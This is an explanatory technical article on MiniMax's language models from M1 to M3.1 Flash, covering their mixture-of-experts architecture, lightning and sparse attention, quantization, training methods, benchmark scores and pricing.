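# MiniMax M3.1 Flash: architecture, benchmark results and pricing

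## What the model is and the terms needed to read its specifications

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a large language model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company that also makes video, speech and music models. MiniMax put it on sale on 19 October 2026 and released its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, on 23 October. The company went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising $619 million (Riley, *MiniMax launches M3.1 Flash model, says it cuts AI agent costs*, 2026).

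The model takes text, images and video as input and produces text. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reports that it has about 428 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token, and a context window of up to 1 million tokens. MiniMax's launch post lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens, $0.015 per million cached input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

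"Flash" is MiniMax's name for its efficiency line. In the launch post, MiniMax described Flash as a balance between efficiency and capability, and promised a later "Pro" model that would put capability first. No model had appeared under that name by early December. MiniMax launched a much larger flagship on 3 December, as 刘 reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026), but called it M4. The company's website then listed its language models as M4, M3.1 Flash and M3.

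### Tokens, parameters and experts

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes. A common English word is often a single token, while a rarer word such as "recalibration" may split into several. As a rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words, or several long novels. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. The instructions, any attached documents, the conversation so far and the answer being written must all fit inside it.

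Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A conventional ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. M3.1 Flash is a mixture of experts, which means that much of the model consists of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A language model is a stack of layers. In an expert layer, a small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M3* lists 60 layers and 128 experts for M3, the model's predecessor, and LabIndex's *MiniMax M3*, an entry in an online model directory, says each token uses 4 experts. So one token in a line of code might go through experts 7, 31, 90 and 112 in one layer, and the next token through four others.

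Dividing 23 billion by 428 billion gives 5.4%, the share of the parameters that act on each token. That is higher than 4 out of 128, which is 3.1%, because some parts of the model have no router in front of them and process every token. Attention is the main example. If M3.1 Flash kept M3's ratio of 4 in 128, a little algebra gives the rough split. Call the always-active parameters *s* and the parameters in the routed experts *r*, both in billions:

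$$s + r = 428, \qquad s + \frac{4}{128}\,r = 23$$

The solution is about 418 billion parameters in the routed experts and about 10 billion that every token uses.

The compute needed per token depends on the number of active parameters rather than the total. Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so M3.1 Flash needs around 46 billion operations per token, excluding attention. A dense model of the same total size would need 856 billion, nearly 19 times as many.

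The model needs enough memory for all 428 billion parameters, even though only 23 billion are active per token, because the next token may need any of the experts. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide from a company that makes compressed versions of open models, therefore tells users to plan for keeping the full set of weights in memory. Activating only some of the parameters reduces the computation per token, but not the memory needed to run the model at home.

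These counts are approximate, and published figures for M3 differ slightly. NVIDIA lists 22 billion active parameters. *MiniMax M3*, a set-up guide from vLLM (a widely used program for running models), lists 427 billion total parameters and 26 billion active. The figures most likely differ because the sources count different components. The active share is between 5% and just over 6% on any of these figures.

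M3.1 Flash is the same size as M3, although the name "Flash" suggests a smaller model. MiniMax's model card for M3 lists the same parameter counts, about 428 billion total and 23 billion active, and the same context of 1 million tokens. The newer model's lower price, higher speed and any gain in capability must therefore come from how MiniMax trained it, how its attention works and how many bits it uses to store each number.

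### Attention and the cost of long context

Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens to process the current one. In the sentence "The nurse handed the patient a form and asked him to sign it," the model needs information from "form", six words earlier, to interpret "it".

It does this with three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, write the standard calculation as follows (here without the index for the separate attention "heads" that run side by side):

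$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value, *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and *o* is the output for the token at position *t*. Suppose there are only three tokens, and their scores after division by the square root of *d* are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the output is the average of the three tokens' values with those weights.

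Ordinary attention requires far more computation for long texts because the sums run over every token up to *t*. In each head, a text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons between queries and keys, while a text of 1 million tokens requires about 500 billion. Lai and colleagues call this growth quadratic because a text a thousand times longer requires a million times as many comparisons.

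How much this matters depends on which of two phases the model is in. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. Its tokens are all known in advance, so the hardware can process thousands of them in parallel and is usually limited by how much arithmetic it can do. In decode, the model produces its answer. Output tokens must come in strict left-to-right order (vLLM, 2026), and the basic procedure commits one token at a time. If a user asks for a 200-token summary of a 10,000-token report, prefill can process the report in a few large batches, but decode then needs 200 passes through the model, each of which can start only after the previous one finishes. Prefill accounts for the user's wait before the first word, and decode determines how fast the words then arrive.

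Serving software keeps the keys and values of the whole text in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each of those 200 passes. For each new token, the model adds a key and value to the cache and reads those already there.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. According to vLLM's (2026) post on running M3.1 Flash, each layer has 4 key-value heads of 128 numbers. Each head stores both a key and a value, which makes 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. At one byte per number, the 60 layers need 61,440 bytes for each token of context. A page of 500 tokens, which takes up perhaps 2 or 3 kilobytes as plain text, needs 31 megabytes of cache, and a single conversation that fills the context of 1 million tokens needs 61 gigabytes.

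Under ordinary attention, the model would have to read the whole 61-gigabyte cache again for every token it writes. The 23 billion active parameters take up 23 gigabytes at one byte each, so beyond about 375,000 tokens of context the model would read more data from the cache than from the weights. Decode speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, and much less on how fast the chip calculates. A chip that can read 8 terabytes per second would take nearly 8 milliseconds per token to read the cache alone, which limits output to about 130 tokens per second. When many users are served at once, a single read of the weights can serve several of them, but each user's cache has to be read separately.

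M3 and M3.1 Flash avoid most of this reading by letting each token attend to only a few selected blocks of the context. They still have to store the full cache, which takes less memory when each number uses fewer bits.

### Quantization

Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits. Developers commonly train and publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. At that precision, 428 billion parameters take up 856 gigabytes. They take up 428 gigabytes at 8 bits and 214 gigabytes at 4 bits.

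Storing parameters in four bits causes rounding errors, because four bits allow only 16 different patterns and the network's parameters vary widely in size. M3.1 Flash uses NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA that reduces these errors by giving each small group of values a shared scale factor. Before scaling, each value can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. If a group has a scale factor of 0.1, a parameter of 0.31 becomes 3 × 0.1, or 0.30, which is close. A parameter of 0.52 has to become either 0.40 or 0.60, and it rounds to 0.60. Whether such errors matter depends on which parts of the model are rounded, and has to be tested.

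In M3.1 Flash those parts are mainly the routed experts, which hold nearly all of the parameters. According to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, MiniMax converted them to 4 bits, but not the shared expert, which every token uses. By vLLM's figures, the published files total 250.1 gigabytes, compared with 451.5 for the 8-bit version of M3. The M3.1 Flash files average about 4.7 bits per parameter rather than 4 because the scale factors take up room and some components keep higher precision. Unsloth has compressed the model further, to as little as 129.4 gigabytes.

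The same method works on the KV cache. Storing each number in four bits would halve the cache from 61,440 bytes per token to 30,720. The scale factors add 3,840, which gives the 34,560 bytes that vLLM reports for M3.1 Flash. At that size, the million-token conversation needs about 35 gigabytes of cache.

### Open weights, agentic tasks and cached input

When a company publishes a model's weights, other people can download the model and run it on their own machines. Without the weights, customers can only send requests to the company's servers and pay its prices. For its first four days on sale, M3.1 Flash was available only as a service, through MiniMax's programming interface, subscription plan and desktop coding application. On the day the weights were released, 凤凰网科技 reported that outside cloud companies including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten already offered the model, and that chip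 makers including Huawei, NVIDIA and AMD supported it. A licence can restrict what people do with open weights, so they are not necessarily open source in the usual sense. M3.1 Flash comes under MiniMax's own community licence, according to the page for Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, a compressed version for home use.

MiniMax built M3.1 Flash largely for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own and uses tools along the way. To fix a bug, for example, a model might search the code for the relevant files, read them, edit a function, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each step is usually a separate call to the model. Riley says a task typically takes dozens of calls, and Lai and colleagues describe workflows with hundreds of interleaved steps of reasoning and action.

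Agents use far more input than the length of their work suggests, because the model retains nothing between calls and the software must resend the whole history each time. Suppose the bug fix begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 40 calls, and adds 2,000 tokens to the history after each call. The last call contains 88,000 tokens, but the 40 calls together contain 1.96 million, and all but 88,000 of those are text the provider has already processed.

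Cached input is that repeated text, which the provider bills at a lower rate. The provider keeps the KV cache from the previous call, loads it, and runs prefill only on the new text. The cache is usable only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one, because the keys and values at any position depend on the tokens before it. If a word near the beginning of the history changes, the provider charges the full rate for everything after it. The input for the bug fix would cost about 29 cents at M3.1 Flash's full rate, or about 4 cents if every repeated token were in the cache.

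This is also why the price per token is a poor guide to the cost per task, which is the total cost of the tokens used to attempt a task. If the agent made 80 calls instead of 40, the input would grow to 7.1 million tokens, and the input bill would roughly triple even with perfect caching.

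## From M1 to the M2 series, June 2025 to spring 2026

MiniMax's M1 model of June 2025 replaced most of its ordinary attention with a kind that needs less computation to process long texts. Four months later, M2 returned to ordinary attention in every layer, and MiniMax published its reasons. M2's three successors kept that design, but MiniMax dropped it again with M3 in June 2026.

### M1 and lightning attention

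M1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. According to MiniMax's technical paper, *MiniMax-M1* (2025), M1 has 456 billion parameters, uses 45.9 billion of them for each token, and accepts up to 1 million tokens of text. MiniMax trained one version to write up to 40,000 tokens per answer and another to write up to 80,000.

Outputs of that length are expensive under ordinary attention because its cost grows quadratically. Linear attention avoids this by leaving out the exponential in the standard formula. What remains is a plain sum of products, which can be regrouped:

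$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i = q_t S_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

*S* is a running summary of the text so far. For each token, the model adds the product of the key and value to *S*, then multiplies the query by *S* to get the output, so it never has to go back to earlier tokens. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, *S* has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million. An ordinary attention head would store 256 million numbers for a million tokens.

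The drawback is that tokens blend together in the summary. In an example with two-number keys and single-number values, token A has key (1, 0) and value 5, and token B has key (0, 1) and value 3, so *S* is (5, 3). A query of (1, 0) returns 5, A's exact value. Token C, with key (0.8, 0.6) and value 10, then adds (8, 6) to *S*, and the same query returns 13. Ordinary attention stores the three tokens separately in its cache, and the exponential can give an exact match far more weight than a near match.

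Lightning attention is a version of linear attention that moves less data between a chip's memory and its processors. It also shrinks the old summary a little at each step, so distant tokens count for less. M1 has one layer of ordinary attention after every seven lightning layers. It inherited this design from MiniMax-Text-01, the model in Li, Gong and colleagues' *MiniMax-01* (2025). The ordinary layers can still look up an exact earlier token, and only they need a cache that grows with the text.

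MiniMax calculated that M1 needs less than half as much compute as DeepSeek R1 to write 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as much to write 100,000. R1 is a Chinese reasoning model with ordinary attention. The figures are based on theoretical counts of operations, so they don't show how much faster M1 ran in practice.

The saving also applied to training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts accounts for much of the cost. MiniMax (2025) put the rental cost of M1's reinforcement learning at $534,700 for 512 NVIDIA H800 chips over three weeks, or about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. This figure excludes earlier stages, including MiniMax's continued training of MiniMax-Text-01 on 7.5 trillion tokens.

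MiniMax also changed the training algorithm. Standard methods divide a token's probability under the updated model by its probability when the model wrote it. If the update would make the token more likely but this ratio is already above a limit, they ignore the token. For example, if the probability of "Wait" has risen from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, so with a limit of 1.2, "Wait" is left out of the update. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this kept removing rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark where a chain of reasoning changes direction. MiniMax's method, CISPO, caps the ratio but keeps the token. In a test on another company's 32-billion-parameter model, it matched a rival method in half the training steps. MiniMax also used CISPO for the M2 series.

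M1's hybrid design also caused a problem in training. The software that trained the model and the software that generated its answers should have given each token the same probability, but their probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.9, and the model stopped improving. MiniMax traced most of the error to the output layer and fixed it by computing that layer in 32-bit precision. It hadn't seen the problem in smaller, dense models with ordinary attention.

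M1's scores gave little sign that its more efficient attention had hurt it. On OpenAI-MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right one of several similar passages in a long text, the 80,000-token version scored 73.4% at 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.8% and OpenAI's o3 scored 56.5%. M1 did less well in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real reported bugs so that the project's tests pass, it solved 56.0% of the problems, while Claude 4 Opus solved 72.5%.

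MiniMax charged $0.40 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $1.30 for longer ones. Output cost $2.20 per million in both cases.

### Why M2 went back to full attention

MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025 (Willison, *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, 2025). The new model had a different architecture from M1, and MiniMax trained it on 29.2 trillion tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the series' technical report, lists 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active, about a fifth of M1's active count. M2 saved compute by using fewer parameters for each token, whereas M1 had saved it on attention.

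M2 has 256 small experts and sends each token through 8 of them, while M1 had 32 experts. In earlier MiniMax tests on models with 17.8 billion parameters, replacing 32 experts, 2 of them active, with 128 smaller ones, 8 of them active, raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 19.6 to 24.1. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by only 0.4 points. The total and active parameter counts stayed the same. Using more, smaller experts lets the router match experts to tokens much more finely, because there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts out of 128, compared with 496 ways to choose 2 out of 32.

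The return to full attention surprised many outside developers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, responded in a post, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, and wrote that the main obstacle was measuring what cheaper attention loses. When MiniMax developed MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the usual tests, including MMLU, MATH and the long-text test LongBench. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from several places. An agent does this when it traces a crash from the function that failed to the function that called it, and then to the settings file that supplied the bad value.

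By the time of the post, strong models scored so high on the four tests Sun named that the results no longer separated them. MiniMax then built substitute tests for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on those too. But Sun didn't know whether the substitutes would still predict real performance in a larger model, and finding out would have taken a great deal of compute. Neither the post nor the technical report gives scores for the original deficit, so its size is unclear.

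Sun's other three reasons concerned serving the model to customers. The first was that linear attention makes it harder to reuse cached prompts. With ordinary attention, if a new prompt shares its first 50,000 tokens with an old one of 60,000, the server can drop the last 10,000 entries from the cache and reuse the rest. Linear attention has already mixed those 10,000 tokens into its summary, so the server needs a copy saved after the first 50,000. Speculative decoding, in which a small draft component proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, raises a similar problem. If the large model rejects some of the tokens, the server has to restore an earlier summary. Linear attention was also far more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store the summary with few bits. Sun thought all three problems could be solved.

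MiniMax did publish results for sliding-window attention, another method that reduces compute, in which each token attends only to a fixed stretch of text just before it. The company converted some of M2's attention to sliding windows and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. Short-text scores barely changed, with MMLU at 85.6 with sliding windows and 85.5 without them. Scores on two retrieval tests stayed at 99 at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, sliding windows lowered the score on one test from 99 to 93 and on the other, which asks for the most common words in a long list, from 90 to 72.

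The pattern was less clear after fine-tuning for practical tasks. The windowed model solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, against 54.7% for full attention, and scored 21.0 against 32.5 on simulated telecom support. It did better on simulated retail support, scoring 67.5 against 62.3. MiniMax concluded that the losses were mostly in tasks longer than 32,000 tokens, which include much of the work M2 was built for.

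These results are weaker evidence against efficient attention in general. MiniMax had converted a model that began with full attention, and Sun's explanation was that the parts of a network that look up distant text form early in training and hardly change later. A model trained with windows from the beginning might learn to compensate. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected to readers who took Sun's post to mean that efficient attention was dead. tscholak's team was building hybrid models and so had a stake in the answer, but the post supports the objection, because Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on the problem and expected the benefits to grow as contexts became longer.

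Full attention also required M2 to keep a large cache. M2 has 62 layers with 8 key-value heads each. If each head stores 128 numbers per key and per value, as in M3.1 Flash, every token of context adds about 127,000 numbers to the cache. At one byte per number, the cache for a full context takes 25 gigabytes. Beyond about 77,000 tokens, M2 would read more data from the cache than from its active parameters for each token it writes.

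M2's context was also much shorter than M1's. The technical report gives 192K, or 196,608 tokens if K means 1,024. *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, lists 204,000 tokens of input and up to 131,000 of output, both text only. It lists the licence as MIT, a permissive licence that allows commercial use.

MiniMax priced M2 at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and served it at about 100 tokens per second. The model scored 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to MiniMax's model card. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave the model a score of 61 on its index of ten benchmarks, the highest for an open-weight model at the time.

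M2 alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and its earlier reasoning has to stay in the conversation history. Some software deletes old reasoning to save tokens, but MiniMax warned developers not to do this with M2 because the model would have to work out its plan again at every step. Keeping the reasoning makes M2's prompts longer, which makes cached input more valuable.

### M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7

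The three later releases kept M2's architecture. MiniMax attributes their gains to post-training, especially to more tasks where a computer could check the model's work.

MiniMax built its coding tasks from accepted GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, and had an agent build a working copy of each project. For example, a pull request might fix a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. At least one test fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code, while perhaps 200 others pass on both. The model receives the old code and a description of the bug, and succeeds only if the failing test now passes and the other 200 still do. MiniMax made further tasks by adding bugs, merging several changes into one, or asking the model to write the test instead of the fix.

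The reinforcement learning ran on a system called Forge, which treats the agent software as a separate part, so that MiniMax could train with hundreds of different agent programs. The reward for each step has three parts:

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The first term penalises faults along the way, such as badly formatted tool calls, the second rewards finishing sooner, and the last rewards success at the task. If two agents fix the same bug, one that reads five files at once therefore earns more than one that reads them in turn. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, found several of M2's design choices conventional on their own but thought the combination, including this use of time in training, more revealing.

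Forge also avoids repeated work. When several inputs begin with the same text, it processes that text only once. In the previous section's 40-call bug fix, only 88,000 of the 1.96 million input tokens were distinct, so Forge would cut the input by a factor of 22. MiniMax reports speedups of up to 40 times.

A second problem was that easy tasks finish first. Training on tasks as they finished would mean mostly short, easy tasks early on and hard ones later, which makes learning unstable. Waiting for every task in order would leave chips idle. Forge trains on any finished task within a window at the front of the queue, for example the first 300 of 1,000, and moves the window forward only as the tasks at its front are used up.

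**M2.1** came out on 23 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *MiniMax releases M2.1 AI model for multi-language programming versatility* (2025). MiniMax trained it on more programming languages, on Android and iOS apps, and on office tasks that combine several instructions. In its announcement, MiniMax also promised shorter answers but gave no price. NVIDIA (2026) lists the model's licence as modified MIT.

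M2.1 scored 72.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which sets repair tasks in several programming languages, up from 56.5 for M2. On SWT-bench, where the model has to write test cases, the score rose from 32.8 to 69.3. On SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax's model card lists M2.1 at 74.0 and M2 at 69.4, but the two figures come from different agent programs. When both models used the same program, M2.1 scored 3.2 points higher with one program and 6.0 higher with another. M2.1's score ranged from 67.0 to 74.0 depending on the program, so the choice of program affected the score about as much as the new training did.

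MiniMax released **M2.5** on 12 February 2026. It said it had trained the model in hundreds of thousands of environments, many made from its own staff's work. M2.5 scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified and averaged 22.8 minutes per task, down from 31.3 for M2.1. MiniMax called this 37% faster, which is the increase in tasks per hour; the time per task fell by 27%. Token use per task fell only from 3.72 million to 3.52 million, so most of the gain came from working in parallel.

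M2.5 came in two versions with the same abilities. M2.5-Lightning produced 100 tokens per second and cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens. Standard M2.5 ran at half the speed for half the price. The name "Lightning" refers only to speed, since both versions use full attention. The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"* gives the licence as MIT, while NVIDIA's *MiniMax-M2.5 Overview* lists it as modified MIT.

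MiniMax advertised M2.5-Lightning at $1 for an hour of continuous work. At 100 tokens per second, an hour of output is 360,000 tokens and costs 86 cents, which leaves 14 cents for input, too little for an agent. An average SWE-bench task took 22.8 minutes and used 3.52 million tokens. The model can produce at most 137,000 tokens in that time, so nearly 3.4 million must have been input. At the full rate, that input alone costs about $1 for less than half an hour of work. Caching would lower the bill, but the advertised price fits work in which the model mostly writes and seldom rereads earlier text.

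MiniMax began selling **M2.7** on 18 March 2026 but kept its weights closed. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) described this as a possible change of strategy. MiniMax released the weights on 12 April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026). The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, lists M2.7's context as 204,800 tokens, slightly longer than M2.5's 196,608.

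MiniMax presented M2.7 as its first model to take part in its own development. According to the launch post, an internal version read the logs of training experiments, found faults and corrected code, doing 30% to 50% of the work in that process. Researchers still made the main decisions. In another trial, the model spent more than 100 rounds improving the software around a coding agent, which raised the agent's results on MiniMax's internal tests by 30%. The gain came from adjusting settings and adding a check for endless loops, not from new weights.

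The technical report shows that, after more training on office and agent tasks, the model made large gains over M2.5 in some areas and little or none in others. Financial modelling in Excel rose from 33.8 to 57.0, and writing a whole code project from a description rose from 26.6 to 39.8. SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, rose only from 55.4 to 56.2, and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 85.2 to 81.8.

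Scores are hard to compare across the whole series because the tests also changed. For M2.7, MiniMax reported a score on SWE-bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified, where the leading models were already clustered around 80% by December 2025. A harder version 2.0 replaced the original Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, and M2's score dropped from 46.3 to 30.0. M2.1 scored 88.6 on VIBE, MiniMax's own app-building test, while the stronger M2.5 scored 54.2 on its replacement, VIBE-Pro.

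The biggest improvement MiniMax claims for the series is on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. M2 scored 44.0 and M2.7 scored 77.8, a gain of 33.8 points. But M2.7 could clear its history when the context began to fill, and M2 couldn't in that run. With a similar aid, M2 had scored 56.9, which makes the gain closer to 21 points.

The table lists the M1 and M2 models as MiniMax launched them. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

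| Model | Release | Total / active parameters | Attention | Context (tokens) | Input | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 16 June 2025 | 456 / 45.9 billion | 7 lightning layers to 1 full | 1 million | Text | 0.40 / 2.20 up to 200,000 tokens of input; 1.30 / 2.20 above |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 229.9 / 9.8 billion | Full | 197,000 to 204,000 | Text | 0.30 / 1.20 |
| M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | 229.9 / 9.8 billion | Full | About 197,000 | Text | None in the announcement |
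| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 229.9 / 9.8 billion | Full | 196,608 | Text | 0.15 / 1.20; Lightning 0.30 / 2.40 |
| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 229.9 / 9.8 billion | Full | 204,800 | Text | None in the launch post |

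## M3 and MiniMax Sparse Attention, June 2026

MiniMax launched M3 on 1 June 2026 and promised to publish the weights within ten days. NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026), an early reference page, dates the weights' release on the model-sharing site Hugging Face to 7 June. M3 restored M1's 1-million-token context, added support for images and video, and replaced M2's full attention with MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which M3.1 Flash also uses.

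### Design and training

M3 has about 428 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the M2 models. It uses about 23 billion of them per token, more than twice as many as the M2 models use. According to MiniMax's configuration file, the first 3 of its 60 layers have ordinary attention and no experts. The other 57 use MSA and send each token through 4 of 128 experts plus a shared expert.

The sizes in that file account for the published totals. Each expert has three tables of 6,144 × 3,072 numbers, or 56.6 million parameters. With 128 experts in each of 57 layers, the routed experts hold 413 billion parameters, slightly below the 418 billion estimated from the ratio of 4 in 128. Each token passes through four experts per layer, which add up to 12.9 billion parameters across the 57 layers. Attention, the shared experts and the first three layers add 10.6 billion, for an active total of 23.5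 billion. Including the image encoder and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back would raise that to about 27 billion, which may be why vLLM lists 26 billion.

The image encoder accepts pictures up to 2,016 pixels on a side and cuts them into squares 14 pixels wide. It then merges the squares in groups of four, so a full-size picture takes 5,184 tokens, about as many as ten pages of text.

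MiniMax trained M3 on text, images and video together from the first step, instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. It found that interleaved data, such as a web page with a chart between two paragraphs, mattered more than people commonly assume. The company also wrote that its rebuilt data pipeline could now supply around 100 trillion tokens. MiniMax's post describes only what the pipeline can do, though VentureBeat took the figure as the size of M3's training set.

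MiniMax trained M3 for coding with a simulated user that clarifies requirements, asks for corrections and switches tasks mid-session, because real users rarely give an agent one complete instruction without following up. Developers can turn M3's reasoning on or off, or let the model turn it on as needed.

### Scores and reception

VentureBeat compared M3's published scores with those of DeepSeek-V4 Pro Max, which is also a new open-weight model, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the week before.

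| Test | Task | M3 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro Max | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Hard repairs to real software | 59.0 | 55.4 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 66.0 | 67.9 | 74.6 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 83.5 | 83.4 | – |
| MCP Atlas | Using several outside tools | 74.2 | 73.6 | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 70.1 | – | 83.4 |

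M3 was roughly level with DeepSeek's much larger 1.6-trillion-parameter model and about 10 points behind Opus 4.8. MiniMax ran M3 on its own infrastructure. Changing the agent program had moved M2.1's score on one coding test by 7 points, so gaps of a point or two between different companies' models mean little. MiniMax also reported two different scores for OSWorld-Verified, 70.06% in the launch post and 75.2% in the table published with the weights.

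M3's coding gains over the M2 series were modest. It scored 2.8 points more than M2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, and its 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified was almost the same as M2.5's 80.2%.

Most of the published benchmarks also barely test the longer context. In BrowseComp, MiniMax discarded the whole history whenever it passed 64,000 tokens, so M3 used only a small part of its context window. One exception is LOCA-bench, an agent test that MiniMax ran with 256,000 tokens of material. M3 scored 49.3 on it.

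MiniMax relied more on long demonstrations to show what the context was for. In one, M3 worked for about 24 hours on a program for multiplying matrices on NVIDIA chips. Over 1,959 tool calls and 147 submitted versions, it raised the program's speed from 7.6% to 71.3% of the hardware's maximum. Its best version was the 145th, while most other models had stopped improving within 30 submissions. MiniMax's chart shows M3 finishing slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, though Opus needed far fewer attempts. In another demonstration, M3 spent nearly 12 hours reproducing the main experiments of a prize-winning research paper.

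On 26 May, before the launch, Skyler Miao, who leads research and development at MiniMax, posted a diagram of MSA with speedups of 9.7 times for prefill and 15.6 times for decode. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reported that almost all readers took it as a preview of M3.

The developers VentureBeat quoted after the launch were enthusiastic. The team behind the coding agent Cline praised MiniMax for cutting "compute & cost to 1/20th" of the previous generation. MiniMax had claimed that reduction only for compute per token at 1 million tokens of context, not for cost, and the saving is much smaller in shorter conversations.

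VentureBeat also recommended M3 to companies that wanted to run a model on their own machines, but it did so before the licence was known. The licence is stricter than M2's MIT licence. It allows non-commercial use, but commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and notify MiniMax. Businesses with annual revenue above $20 million need written permission.

### How MSA selects what to read

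MSA stores every token's key and value separately and selects which ones to read for each new token, unlike the lightning attention that MiniMax had given up with M2. A server can therefore cut the cache off at any token, which removes two of the problems Sun had described, one with cached prompts and the other with speculative decoding.

M3 uses grouped-query attention, with 64 query heads and 4 key-value heads per layer, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. MSA makes a separate selection for each of the four groups of query heads.

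It first divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens. At position 1,000,000 there are 7,813 blocks, and the last is half full. A small component called the indexer then produces one extra query per group for the current token, and compares it with an extra key that it has stored for every earlier token. All four groups use the same extra keys. For the token at position *i*, an earlier token *j* and group *r*, Lai and colleagues define the score as

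$$S_{i,j}^{(r)} = \frac{q_i^{(r)} \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *q* and *k* are the indexer's own query and key, and *d* is their length, 128. The score of block *b* is the highest score of any token in it:

$$M_{i,b}^{(r)} = \max_{j \in b,\; j \le i} S_{i,j}^{(r)}$$

One highly relevant token is enough for the model to read its whole block. If blocks had only four tokens, for example, a block with token scores of 0, 0, 6 and 0 would get a block score of 6 and rank above one with scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2, despite having a lower average.

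The indexer selects 16 blocks for each group. The block that contains the current token always takes one of the 16 places, because nearby words nearly always matter, and the other 15 go to the highest scores. The model then performs ordinary attention, with its full-size queries, keys and values, over the tokens in those blocks:

$$o_i^{(h)} = \sum_{j \in T_i^{(r)}} \alpha_{i,j}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(r)}$$

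*T* is the set of selected tokens for the group, *h* is one of its 16 query heads, and the weights α sum to 1 over *T* alone. The indexer's scores determine which tokens are in *T* but do not affect the weights.

Sixteen blocks of 128 tokens contain at most 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of a full context. This limit applies to each group in each layer. The four groups can select different blocks, and each layer selects again, so the model can draw on many more tokens. When Lai and colleagues plotted the selections, every group favoured recent blocks and the first block of the text, but the groups differed in which of the more distant blocks they selected.

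### One decode step at 1 million tokens

MSA saves most in decode, where the chip spends much of its time fetching data. According to vLLM, each token has 1,024 bytes of keys and values and 128 bytes of index key in each layer, at one byte per number. With 1 million tokens of context, full attention reads 1,024 megabytes of keys and values per layer for every token the model generates. MSA reads 128 megabytes of index keys and about 2 megabytes of keys and values for the selected tokens, a total of about 130 megabytes, or 12.7% as much.

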